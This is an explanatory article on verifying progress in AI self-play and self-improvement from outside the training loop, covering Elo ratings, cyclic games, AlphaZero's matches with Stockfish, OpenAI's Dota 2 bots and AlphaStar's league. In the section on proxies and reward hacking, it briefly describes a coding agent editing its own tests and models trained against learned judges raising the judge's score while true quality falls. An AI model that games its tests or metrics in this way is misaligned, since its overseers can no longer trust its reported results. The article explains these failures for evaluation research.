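# External verification of progress in AI self-improvement and self-play

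## What it means to check progress from outside the training loop

An AI system improves itself when it trains on games, answers or code it generated. The oldest successful method of this kind is self-play, in which a program learns a game by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself. The backgammon program TD-Gammon learned this way in the 1990s, and researchers have since used self-play to build strong programs for chess, Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft II. Developers of language models use a related method, the self-training loop, in which a model trains repeatedly on problems, answers or code it produced. Recursive self-improvement is more ambitious because AI improves the process that builds AI, so each generation helps make the next one better. Several AI companies now publish attempts to measure this kind of improvement.

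All of these methods need a way to distinguish real gains from gains that appear only on the system's own measure. They usually rely on an external signal, meaning a measure of performance that the learning system does not produce and cannot alter. Many signals are only partly external.

### How the two loops work

The outline of self-play below follows *Lc0 training* (2018), a guide for volunteers on the Leela Chess Zero project. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program that learns the same way as AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for chess, shogi and Go. Training starts from the rules of chess and a neural network with random settings.

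1. The current network plays games against itself. At first the moves are close to random, but every game still ends in a win, a loss or a draw.
2. The project's software gathers a batch of these games (32,000 in one series of networks from 2018).
3. Training adjusts the network so that it predicts the winning moves and the winners in that batch more accurately.
4. The adjusted network takes the place of the old one, and the cycle starts over.

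A self-training loop is similar to self-play but has no opponent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes the standard method. A language model writes worked solutions to a set of problems, a check keeps the solutions that reach the correct answer, the model trains on those, and the retrained model writes the next set. The check determines which results count as successes, as the rules of chess do in self-play, but it is a coarser filter. A solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning and a lucky guess, and the model then trains on the bad reasoning.

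### The verifier and the reference point

A signal of progress has two parts, a verifier and a reference point. The verifier decides whether an outcome counts as success, and can be the rules of a game, a program, a proof checker, a model or a person. The reference point is the fixed standard used to measure the score, such as an outside opponent, a known solution or human work. For example, if a system wins nine games out of ten, the verifier determines which games it won, but the win rate means little unless we also know the opponent.

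In self-play, the verifier is external. The rules of chess, for example, don't change as the network trains. The opponent, however, is a copy of the learner and gets stronger as the learner does. *PyTAG* (2024), a study of learning agents in tabletop games, found that in most games the self-play win rate stayed close to 50% throughout training, so it gave little indication of whether the agents were improving. In tic-tac-toe, the win rate fell almost to zero as the agents got better, because two competent players draw.

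Keeping an old version frozen as the opponent gives a steadier reference point, but it shows only whether the new version plays better against that opponent. *The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play* (2026) compares a modified training method with a baseline in a Chinese card game for two teams, using ten matched pairs of runs that started from the same parent. Both methods improved against the frozen parent, but when they played each other, the difference fluctuated around zero and neither kept a lead. Someone who had seen only the modified method's results against the parent could easily have credited the modification with a gain that the baseline also made.

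Developers can also test the newest network against a pool of its predecessors. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) tracks a Go program this way and presents its nearly straight progress curve as evidence of steady improvement. The curve is reasonable evidence that the newest version's lead over the old ones is growing. However, all the opponents come from one training run and may share the same blind spots.

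In self-training loops, the problem tends to lie in the verifier. Chen and colleagues rank proof checkers as the most reliable verifiers, followed by software tests, models that grade answers, and finally a model's own confidence. They find that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the verifier ranks higher, though they call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. In one experiment they cite, models from three companies criticised their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback, and the amount of new information per round fell by 55%. A single verification step in the third round was enough to restart progress.

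### Elo ratings and what they assume

Self-play projects usually report progress as an Elo rating, a number for playing strength that the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for human players. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, the expected score of A against B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. Equal ratings give 0.5, a lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Only the difference between ratings enters the formula, so the zero is arbitrary. Self-play projects often give their first, random network a rating of 0.

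Suppose that each new generation beats the one before it in 60% of games, which corresponds to a gain of 400 × log10(1.5), or about 70 Elo points. After ten generations the rating has risen by about 704 points, and the Elo formula gives the tenth generation a 98% win rate over the starting network. But the two have never played each other. The 98% is calculated from ten matches between successive generations, assuming that the rating gains add up.

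Self-play assumes that a version which beats its predecessor also beats all earlier ones, as Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019). This assumption can fail in non-transitive games such as rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. In such a game, a learner can win 60% of its games against the previous version at every step and still end up losing to the first, while its chained Elo rating rises the whole way. To guard against this kind of forgetting, OpenAI's Dota 2 program played 20% of its training games against past versions, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In *ShuttleArena*, a simulated badminton game, Ding (2026) found that training mostly against recent opponents tended to level off at around three million steps, perhaps because the players had adapted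 to one narrow style. Ding's table of results among saved versions also contains areas where the winner seems to depend on style rather than overall strength.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. In the proof, two players place their first stones in a code that identifies their strategies, and one then loses on purpose according to a list fixed in advance. With enough room for the code, any pattern of who beats whom is possible, including a very long cycle. No sensible player uses such strategies, and Czarnecki and colleagues expect cycles to shrink as skill approaches perfect play, a shape they compare to a spinning top. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki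 and Gidel, 2023) likewise treats chess and Go as mostly transitive and StarCraft II as partly cyclic. Cycles are therefore probably less of a concern for a program near perfect play, but a program's rating against related versions of itself can't show whether it is near perfect play. *NeuPL* (2022), a study of training whole populations of players, notes that ruling out cycles in a real game would take an exhaustive search of possible strategies.

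Strong programs can beat one another in a cycle. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) examines results among an older Go program called Zen and two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one using only its value network, which judges positions, and the other using only its policy network, which chooses moves. The value version beat the policy version in 70% of games, the policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version in 60%. Elo ratings fitted to these results favoured the policy version over the value version and the value version over Zen, so they predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings.

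Balduzzi and colleagues identify two defects in Elo ratings. First, Elo has no predictive power in cyclic games. Rock, paper and scissors all get the same rating, so the formula predicts an even match between paper and rock, which paper always wins. Second, adding copies of an opponent that a player beats inflates that player's rating. If fifty extra copies of scissors are added to the pool, rock's rating rises above paper's, although rock has not changed. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example without a cycle. A beats B in 55% of games, B beats C in 52%, and A beats C in 90%, but with ten copies of B in the pool, Elo predicts only 63% for A against C. This matters for self-play because a pool of successive networks from one run contains many near-copies.

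Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) ran into the problem of chained ratings in *Leela Zero Score*. They trained a Go program on a small board and promoted a new network whenever it won at least 55% of 400 games against the current best. Ratings calculated only from these matches climbed to about 4,700. They then played the best network against SAI, a separately trained program. It won 48% of games against a version of SAI rated about 3,000 and 15.5% against one rated 3,500. The two scales may not share exactly the same zero, but a network that was really 1,700 points stronger than the 3,000-rated version would be expected to win more than 99.9% of games against it.

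Pasqualini and colleagues attribute a "positive bias" to the use of promotion matches alone. Part of this bias probably comes from luck. A candidate exactly as strong as the current best has about a one in forty chance of scoring 55% over 400 games, and is then credited with about 35 rating points despite being no stronger. The run tested roughly 700 candidates this way.

Self-play ratings can also understate progress. In Leela Chess Zero's 2018 series, the self-play rating fell a long way over about 300 networks while results against outside chess engines stayed flat or improved. The project's guide calls self-play Elo "crude" and advises volunteers not to get excited or distressed by it. *Where do I start?*, the project's page of answers for newcomers, adds that self-play tends to exaggerate gains, and that a network could beat all its sibling networks and still do worse against other engines.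 Matches against outside engines are the obvious fix, but they cover only opponents that already exist. A stricter test is to train an opponent specifically to beat one fixed player. Researchers call the amount that opponent can win the player's exploitability.

### What a game gives a learner

Despite these difficulties, games are an unusually good setting for learning. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) credits them with repeatable interaction, well-defined objectives and feedback that scales. Games have four distinct advantages, which other tasks lack to different degrees.

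The rules of a game determine exactly who won, so nobody has to judge the outcome. Proof checking in mathematics comes close to this. Software tests also give a definite result, but a program can pass every test and still be wrong. There is no comparable check for a research proposal or a business report, so someone has to judge how good it is.

Trials take few resources and are practically unlimited. Pasqualini and colleagues' program played 1.4 million games against itself on a small board. Tasks that run entirely on a computer can share this advantage, but it doesn't extend to laboratory experiments, medical treatments, or research projects that take a month to show whether an idea was good.

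In self-play, the opponent improves along with the learner. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues explain that this matters because a player facing a much weaker opponent wins nearly every game whatever it does, so small changes in its play don't affect the result and training gets no signal. A fixed set of exercises stops being useful for the same reason once a model can solve them. Outside competitive games there is usually no natural opponent, which is one reason to have language models write problems for themselves.

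A chess program is meant to win at chess, and its training rewards winning, so the score is itself the goal. This is true of almost no real task. People want useful software and true research, but training rewards something countable. More computing power allows more trials, but it does not bring the reward any closer to what people want.

### Proxies, reward hacking, hidden tests and transfer

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the thing one wants. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues retell an old story of two Cambridge tutors. One boasted of teaching the smartest boy in Britain, and the other said he was teaching the best test-taker. The second boy came top in the Tripos, the university's examination, and is now forgotten. The first was Lord Kelvin or James Clerk Maxwell, depending on who tells the story. The examination mark was a fairly good proxy for talent, but among the top students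 it ranked a less talented one first.

Training on a game can also optimise a proxy for winning. Pasqualini and colleagues trained their network to maximise its margin in points, whereas the usual method rewards only the win. In balanced positions the network kept trying to enlarge its lead when a narrow victory was available, and lost as a result. It won one game in fifteen against a strong amateur. Chen and colleagues describe a similar pattern in language models trained against learned judges, where true quality rises for a while and then falls as training pushes the judge's score up.

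Reward hacking is raising a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. For example, a student who buys a stolen exam paper gets a higher mark without learning any mathematics. The opportunities for it depend on what the learner can access. A chess program cannot edit the rules of chess, but a coding agent with access to its own tests may be able to change them.

A hidden test is one that the system being improved never sees before taking it and that evaluators score only once, like a sealed exam paper that students open in the examination hall. If developers try many versions on the test and keep the best, they select partly for luck, even though no version saw the questions beforehand. In the same way, when 700 candidates go through a promotion gate, some pass by luck.

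Transfer is improvement on tasks that were not part of training, as when someone who learned Spanish finds Portuguese easier to read. A verifier for one task cannot detect it. A Go rating measures only skill at Go, even when evaluators anchor it carefully to outside opponents, and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* warns that self-play can produce "brittle competence". A hidden test has the same limit if it uses the same kind of problem as the training set. To measure transfer, evaluators need a different task with its own verifier.

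## AlphaZero: measuring self-play by matches with outside programs

AlphaZero is the best-known program that learned entirely from self-play and then faced opponents outside its training. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, developed it from AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go. Earlier AlphaGo programs had learned partly from records of human games, but AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero started from random play, given only the rules. AlphaZero used one algorithm for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, but trained a separate network for each game.

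### Network, search, result, update

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes the AlphaGo Zero loop. A neural network takes a board position and outputs p, a probability for each possible move, and v, an estimate of the result between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win).

The program does not simply play the move with the highest p. Before each move it explores possible continuations 1,600 times in a tree search, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each time, the search follows the moves with the highest value of

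Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through the move, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c is a constant. Early on, the search favours moves with a high P. As N grows, the second term shrinks and the choice depends more on Q. When the search ends, the program picks its move according to how often the search tried each one.

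When the game ends, the rules give a result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large weights, where π is the search's share of visits to each move. The (z − v)² term brings the network's estimate closer to the actual result, and the other term brings its move probabilities closer to the search's choices. The updated network guides the search in the next games.

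The network therefore learns partly from its own outputs, because they steer the search. This works because the search plays far better than the network alone. The finished AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. The game result is the external part of the signal, and it keeps the search and the network from merely matching each other's outputs.

The one small exception was that AlphaGo Zero, to save computing time, resigned games it estimated to be clearly lost, so its own judgement replaced the rules in those games. Silver and colleagues checked this by playing 10% of games to the end, and they set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations would be in games AlphaGo Zero could have won.

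### The 55% test and why AlphaZero dropped it

After every 1,000 training steps, AlphaGo Zero tested its new network in a 400-game match against the best network so far. The new network had to win 55% of the games to replace the best one, much the same rule that Pasqualini and colleagues used. The winner then generated the next batches of 25,000 training games. Silver and colleagues set the threshold above 50% "to avoid selecting on noise alone". The test was meant to keep the training games good, not to measure absolute strength.

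AlphaZero continually updates a single network and always generates games with the latest version, without any such test. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) gives little reason for the change beyond not having to wait for an iteration to finish.

The test games took fairly little computation. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run produced about 700 candidates, so testing them took some 280,000 games, against 4.9 million games of self-play. The delay in adopting better networks probably mattered more. A candidate with a true win rate of 53% against the current best has only about a one in five chance of passing a 400-game test, so many real improvements would have gone unused while an older network kept generating games.

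Dropping the test could have let a bad update spoil the training data. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that independent AlphaZero runs nevertheless reached similar strength. Without the test, though, nothing inside the loop checked whether the newest network was better than the previous one, so that evidence had to come from separate matches.

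### The matches

The AlphaGo Zero paper had already described ratings from AlphaGo's games against itself as "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". To correct for this, Silver and colleagues included two earlier versions' matches against human professionals, AlphaGo Fan against Fan Hui and AlphaGo Lee against Lee Sedol, when they calculated the rating scale.

On the Elo scale, AlphaGo Zero led AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version, by 327 points. That gap corresponds to an expected win rate of 87%, and AlphaGo Zero won 89 games out of 100. The prediction was good, but the two programs were similar. Master used the same algorithm and network design, with human games and hand-written features added. AlphaGo Zero's published evaluation included no games against people, so its comparison with human players depended on AlphaGo Lee, which had beaten Lee Sedol 4–1.

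Chess and shogi already had strong programs built outside DeepMind. Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship, and elmo was the 2017 computer shogi champion. Both combined very fast search with evaluation rules that people had refined over many years. The table gives the main results, with wins, draws and losses from AlphaZero's side.

| Program and year | Opponent | Result | Thinking time |
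|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 (trained 3 days) | AlphaGo Lee | 100 wins, 0 losses | 2 hours per player, plus overtime |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 (trained 40 days) | AlphaGo Master | 89 wins, 11 losses | 2 hours per player, plus overtime |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | Stockfish 8 (chess) | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses | 1 minute per move |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | elmo (shogi) | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 1 minute per move |
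| AlphaZero, 2017 | AlphaGo Zero, 3-day version (Go) | 60 wins, 40 losses | 1 minute per move |
| AlphaZero, 2018 | Stockfish 8 (chess) | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| AlphaZero, 2018 | elmo (shogi) | won 91.2% of games | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| AlphaZero, 2018 | AlphaGo Zero (Go) | won 61% of games | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |

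In the 2017 chess match, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million. AlphaZero made up for the lower number by using its network to choose which lines to examine. It won 28 games, 25 of them with the white pieces.

### The dispute over the 2017 match

The result surprised the chess world. Doggers collected reactions from grandmasters and from Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, in *AlphaZero Chess*. Romstad called the match results "not particularly meaningful" because of the time control and Stockfish's settings. Pineta reposted his comment in *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*.

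His clearest point was that playing at a fixed minute per move made Stockfish's time management useless. Its developers had put a lot of effort into making it recognise critical moments and spend longer on them.

Stockfish's memory setting was also odd. Chess engines store positions they have analysed in a hash table to avoid analysing them again. Stockfish ran 64 threads with a 1-gigabyte hash table, which probably fills within seconds at 70 million positions a second. Strong engines also normally use an opening book and endgame tables, but the 2017 description of the match settings mentions neither.

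Stockfish 8 was also a year old. *ELO progression measured by year*, which uses ratings from the independent list CCRL, lists asmFish, a rewritten version of Stockfish, as the best engine at the end of 2017, with 3,352 points against 3,301 for Stockfish 8. AlphaZero's score of 64 out of 100 corresponds to a lead of about 100 points, so a newer opponent might have cut that lead by around half.

Romstad also called the match a comparison of "apples to orangutans", since AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised neural-network chips and Stockfish on ordinary processors. In the forum thread *Reactions about AlphaZero from top GMs*, a poster named Laskos replied that time management was a strange thing to complain about after a score of 28–0. This is a fair reply about which program was stronger, but the objections matter more for judging the size of the lead.

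### The 2018 rematch

The 1,000-game match in the 2018 paper addressed most of the complaints. Each program had three hours per game to divide freely among its moves, plus 15 seconds for each move. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in its championship win, with 32 gigabytes of hash memory and endgame tables (Pete, 2018, *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*).

AlphaZero still won clearly, scoring 57.5%, but its lead of about 52 Elo points was roughly half the 2017 figure. Better conditions for Stockfish probably explain some of the drop. Longer thinking time also leads to more draws, and Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress Elo differences in chess.

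They also played several extra matches:

- AlphaZero beat the newest development version of Stockfish, from January 2018.
- It beat a version of Stockfish with a strong opening book, though Stockfish won a substantial number of games when AlphaZero had the black pieces. Silver and colleagues attribute some of the extra losses to the random variation they added to AlphaZero's opening moves to avoid duplicate games.
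- It won from each of the common human openings they tried and from the openings used in the 2016 championship.
- It beat Stockfish with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Pete reports that Stockfish came out ahead only when it had thirty times as long.

The hardware objection has no complete answer, because Stockfish cannot use Google's chips and AlphaZero was not designed for ordinary processors. The matches in which AlphaZero had less thinking time than Stockfish partly address it by showing how far AlphaZero's computing could be cut before it lost its lead.

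Another limitation is that DeepMind organised every match. AlphaZero could not influence the scoring, but its developers chose the opponents, settings and time limits, and in 2017 some of those choices favoured their program. DeepMind released 210 sample games but not the program, so outsiders could not repeat the matches. Leela Chess Zero, which learns the same way, has since played Stockfish and other engines in public tournaments.

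### Why ratings from self-play run high

Stockfish's developers also measure progress mostly against their own program, by playing a version with a proposed change against the current one. Independent lists such as CCRL instead rate engines by their results against many different engines. Chess players have long noticed that gains look larger in the developers' tests than on these lists.

One likely reason is that two versions of an engine evaluate positions in much the same way. If the newer one searches slightly deeper, it can repeatedly exploit what lies just beyond the older one's search. An unrelated opponent makes different mistakes and plays into different positions, where the improvement may not matter. Selection for lucky results also adds to the gap, and probably inflated the ratings of Pasqualini and colleagues' Go program.

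By the end of 2017, CCRL rated asmFish, the best Stockfish relative, about 51 points above Stockfish 8, nearly matching AlphaZero's 52-point lead over Stockfish 8. If those points had carried over to the 2018 AlphaZero matches, the newest Stockfish should have been almost level with AlphaZero. According to Pete, however, AlphaZero's result against it was "virtually identical" to the result against Stockfish 8. The comparison is rough, because CCRL played faster games on a single processor and part of asmFish's gain probably came from faster code. Still, it suggests that rating points gained against other conventional engines helped little against a program built differently.

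John Kominek measured a related effect in the forum thread *The Stockfish ELO problem* (2022). He took CCRL's results for Stockfish 15 and Komodo Dragon 3.1, two of the strongest engines at the time, and kept only the 14 opponents they had in common. On one processor, Stockfish's rating was 3.7 points higher than Komodo's. In their 56 games against each other, Stockfish won five and drew the rest, which corresponds to a lead of 31 points. On four processors, Stockfish's rating was 9 points higher, and its lead in games against Komodo was 22 points. Kominek attributed the difference to Komodo being better at beating weak engines and Stockfish being better against strong ones.

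This comparison shows that an engine's lead can be quite different in a direct match than against a pool of opponents. It does not measure self-play inflation, because there were only five decisive games and Stockfish and Komodo are separate programs.

The choice of openings also changes the result. Ed Schröder, who runs a rating list, pointed out in the same thread that Stockfish's progress looked small on lists that use normal openings and substantial on three that use unusual ones. Kominek estimated that equally strong engines on one processor draw about 94% of their games from normal openings. At that rate, an engine that won all the rest would lead by only about 21 rating points. Openings that favor one side produce more wins and losses, and so larger rating differences. No fixed discount therefore converts a self-play gain into a gain against outside programs.

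Volunteers on the Leela project listed each network's self-play rating next to an estimate of its place on the CCRL list, to catch changes in strength that self-play alone did not reveal (AlwaysHasIt, *Leela Chess Zero Rating List (CCRL Estimate)*). The Chessprogramming wiki's *Playing Strength* recommends playing a very large number of games against a wide range of opponents.

### What winning does not establish

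The matches are strong evidence that AlphaZero played better chess than the versions of Stockfish it faced, under the stated conditions. The algorithm worked for chess and shogi as well as Go, but each trained network played only one game. DeepMind acknowledged in *AlphaZero* (2018) that very highly skilled AI systems often fail "when presented with even slightly modified tasks". DeepMind later adapted the training method for AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs that a computer checks.

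Agreement with human experts can also be a misleading measure of progress in playing strength. Silver and colleagues trained a second Go network to imitate human moves. It predicted professionals' moves 54% of the time, against 49% for the self-taught network, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

A match against Stockfish does not test how well a program predicts human moves, an ability that someone building a chess tutor would need. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) found that neither Stockfish nor Leela predicted human moves well. A network similar to Leela's, trained on human games and used without search, did much better.

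Even within one game, a high rating can hide gaps in a program's play. Human beginners learn ladders, a capturing sequence, early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training, when it already played other parts of the game well. Opponents that are trying to play good Go may never expose such a gap. It took programs trained specifically as attackers to find serious weaknesses in KataGo, a strong open-source Go program that also learned by self-play.

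## Dota 2 and StarCraft II: measuring self-play by games against people

DeepMind could test AlphaZero against Stockfish and elmo, which were already strong chess and shogi programs. Dota 2 and StarCraft II, two video games with large professional scenes, had no programs that strong. No StarCraft program had beaten a professional player, and Dota's built-in bots were weak in one-against-one play. OpenAI and DeepMind therefore tested their programs for these games mainly against people.

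In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy a building in each other's base, and each player controls one "hero". In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. In both games, players act in real time and see only part of the map. The game software decided who won, so the verifier was as exact as in chess and the programs could not influence it. It is harder to judge how much a win over a particular person shows.

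### OpenAI's one-against-one bot

In 2017 OpenAI trained a bot to play one-against-one Dota, mostly by self-play. Its developers rated each version by games against other versions, and also tested the bot against increasingly skilled people. Dota gives players a matchmaking rating (MMR), which is similar to an Elo rating. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), 15% of players are below 1,500 MMR, 58% are below 3,000 and 99.99% are below 7,500.

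| Date in 2017 | Opponent | MMR | Result for the bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Tester | 1,500 | Tester said he was improving faster than the bot |
| Early June | Same level of tester | 1,500 | Won |
| 30 June | Tester | 3,000 | Won most games |
| 8 July | Semi-professional tester | 7,500 | Barely got its first win |
| 7 August | Blitz, former professional | 6,200 | 3–0 |
| 7 August | Pajkatt, professional | 8,500 | 2–1 |
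| 7 August | CC&C, professional | 8,900 | 3–0 |
| 9 August | Arteezy, top professional | 10,000 | 10–0 |
| 10 August | Sumail, top one-against-one player | 8,300 | 6–0 |
| 11 August | Dendi, former world champion | 7,300 | 2–0 |

The bot that played Dendi won 60% of its games against the previous day's version. Two beginner-level versions could have the same win rate. Games against human testers showed what level the bot had reached.

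Games against people were less useful for comparing one strong version with the next, because by August the bot won nearly all of them. Sumail's games are an exception. He lost all six to the 10 August bot but won two of three against the 9 August version. OpenAI's internal rating had risen by only a few points between the two. Nine games are too few to tell whether the bot improved that much overnight.

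Pajkatt beat the bot by buying a magic wand, an item that restores health, unusually early. The bot had never faced this in training, because both copies of it chose their items from a list written by the developers. OpenAI then added his purchases to the list.

Sumail called the bot unbeatable. OpenAI then set it up at The International, Dota's world championship, and invited players to beat it by any means possible. They played more than 1,000 games and found three kinds of exploit:

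- Players lured the computer-controlled soldiers into chasing them around the map, until the bot's tower fell by attrition.
- They bought two items that made them faster than the bot at the start, used the speed for an early kill, and then needed only one more.
- They landed three to five area attacks in quick succession before the bot had gained a level. Several players rated 6,000 to 7,000 managed this.

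Many of these players were therefore rated lower than the professionals who had lost. They won by putting the bot in situations unlike those it met in self-play. Neither the 60% figure nor the match against Dendi had covered such situations.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI next trained a team of five for the full game. In June 2018 OpenAI (2018) announced that this system, OpenAI Five, had started to beat amateur teams under restricted rules. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists its later matches against strong players:

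| Date | Opponent | Wins–losses | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2–1 | Several couriers |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | Several couriers |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a Chinese all-star team | 0–2 | Heroes fixed in advance |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 | Heroes fixed in two games |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 | Heroes fixed in one game, same heroes on both sides in two |
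| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 | Teams chose heroes |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, reigning world champions | 2–0 | Teams chose heroes |

In a normal game, a team shared one courier, a unit that carries items to the heroes and that opponents could kill. In the early matches, every hero had its own invulnerable courier. The couriers constantly delivered healing items, so OpenAI Five could keep attacking when players would normally have to retreat. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reports that many observers felt they were not watching real Dota. OpenAI switched to a single courier six days before the two losses at the championship, but did not think the change had caused the losses.

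The choice of heroes mattered too. In the one game the commentators won, the audience had deliberately picked bad heroes for OpenAI Five, which estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before the game began (OpenAI, 2018). Even the match against OG used only 17 of Dota's 117 heroes and left out some items. OpenAI had tried training with up to 25 heroes, but with the added ones the system reached only about the 95th percentile of players, well short of professional level.

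OpenAI Five's training reward was a proxy for winning. The system earned points for winning, but also for things like gold and destroyed buildings, and it lost points when its heroes died. OpenAI's staff found by accident that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero made it win about 55% of games against the unaltered network. They believe training had missed this improvement because the reward stayed about the same.

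By April 2019, OpenAI Five won 99.9% of games against its version from The International. OpenAI (2019) notes that this figure favours the newer version because the older one had trained on an earlier edition of the game. The main internal rating had a similar bias, and its 83 reference players were mostly earlier versions of OpenAI Five. OpenAI later trained a new system from scratch, which beat the final OpenAI Five in over 98% of games. The list of major matches against people ends with OG, so there is no comparable evidence of how much better the new system would do against professionals.

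### The open event

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI held an online event called Arena, where anyone could play OpenAI Five, to find out whether people could exploit it or beat it reliably. In total, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games. OpenAI Five won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%, and lost 42 to 29 teams.

In 3,140 of the wins, the human team abandoned the game, sometimes right after choosing heroes. Most of these teams were probably losing, but some may have had technical problems. Excluding the abandoned games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%.

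The losses were not spread evenly. The first came only in game 459, according to GamesBeat, which also reports that teams with at least one win won 24% of their games. Including only teams that had won biases this figure upwards, but it is still far above the overall human win rate of 0.6%. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) credits one team with ten wins and three others with three wins in a row. That leaves 23 wins for the other 25 of OpenAI's 29 winning teams, which is too few for each to have won a game, so the sources probably counted teams differently.

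ONE Esports reports that the team with ten straight wins consistently used split-pushing, attacking in separate parts of the map and avoiding large fights. OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group fights, so this strategy probably kept it from playing to its strengths. Ten straight wins with the same strategy are good evidence of a weakness that other teams could have learned to exploit.

### AlphaStar's league

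DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, where self-play is prone to rock-paper-scissors cycles because each type of army unit has a counter. An agent can keep switching to the counter of its current type until it returns to the first. The paper *AlphaStar* (2019) adds that some strategies are easier to improve than others, so training concentrates on those and the neglected strategies look worse than they are.

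One remedy is to train against all past versions equally, but many of those games are wasted on opponents that the agent always beats. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, instead choose each past opponent with a probability proportional to

(1 − x)^p

where x is the agent's chance of beating that opponent and p controls how strongly the choice favours difficult ones. An opponent that always loses has x = 1 and is never chosen.

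This rule was part of a larger system, the league, with three types of agent. All began as networks trained to imitate human games.

1. Main agents try to beat everyone. They played 35% of their games by ordinary self-play, 50% against past players chosen by the rule above, and the remaining 15% mostly against old opponents that they could no longer beat.
2. Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the current main agents. Once one of them beats all the main agents in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, the league saves a frozen copy and resets the exploiter to its starting network.
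3. League exploiters look for strategies that beat every player in the league.

An exploiter can be useful even if its only strength is one surprise attack that a competent player would stop easily, because the main agent has to learn to stop it too. DeepMind trained three main agents, one for each race (Terran, Protoss and Zerg), alongside three main exploiters and six league exploiters. The training produced almost 900 saved players in 44 days.

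Smaller experiments show that a rating alone would not have revealed the problem. Plain self-play reached an internal Elo rating of 1,519, close to the 1,540 of a method that mixed self-play with weighted selection of opponents. But when Vinyals and colleagues measured each agent's win rate against the past version that beat it most often, plain self-play averaged 46% and the mixed method 71%. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. That comparison is less independent, because some of the test opponents came from a league with exploiters.

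### Anonymous games on the public ladder

AlphaStar won its first ten games against professionals, in December 2018, beating Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. The conditions favoured the program, which could see more of the map at once than a human player, had looser limits on its speed, and played only one race on one map. TLO was also not playing his usual race. An early version that had to move a camera around the map, as people do, later lost a game to MaNa.

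For the 2019 evaluation, DeepMind had AlphaStar play through the camera view and limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds. The program took about 110 milliseconds to act on what it saw. It also decided in advance when to look next, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could react late to events in between. TLO approved the conditions, though he was a member of the project and co-wrote the paper.

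AlphaStar then played on Battle.net, the game's official online service, whose matchmaking system chose the opponents and maps. It used anonymous accounts and played only people who had agreed to take part in the experiment, as most did. DeepMind tested it at three stages, and stopped the middle test early because AlphaStar was no longer anonymous after 50 games. For the last stage, DeepMind spread the games over several accounts.

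The final agents played 30 games per race and reached ratings of 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. All three were at Grandmaster level, the highest league, and above 99.8% of roughly 90,000 active ranked players on the European server. The version trained only to imitate human games averaged 3,699, above 84% of players. DeepMind calculated the final ratings itself, using a formula from Blizzard, the game's publisher. As a check, it applied the method to TLO's last 200 matches and got 6,334, compared with his official average of 6,336.

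### The spinning top

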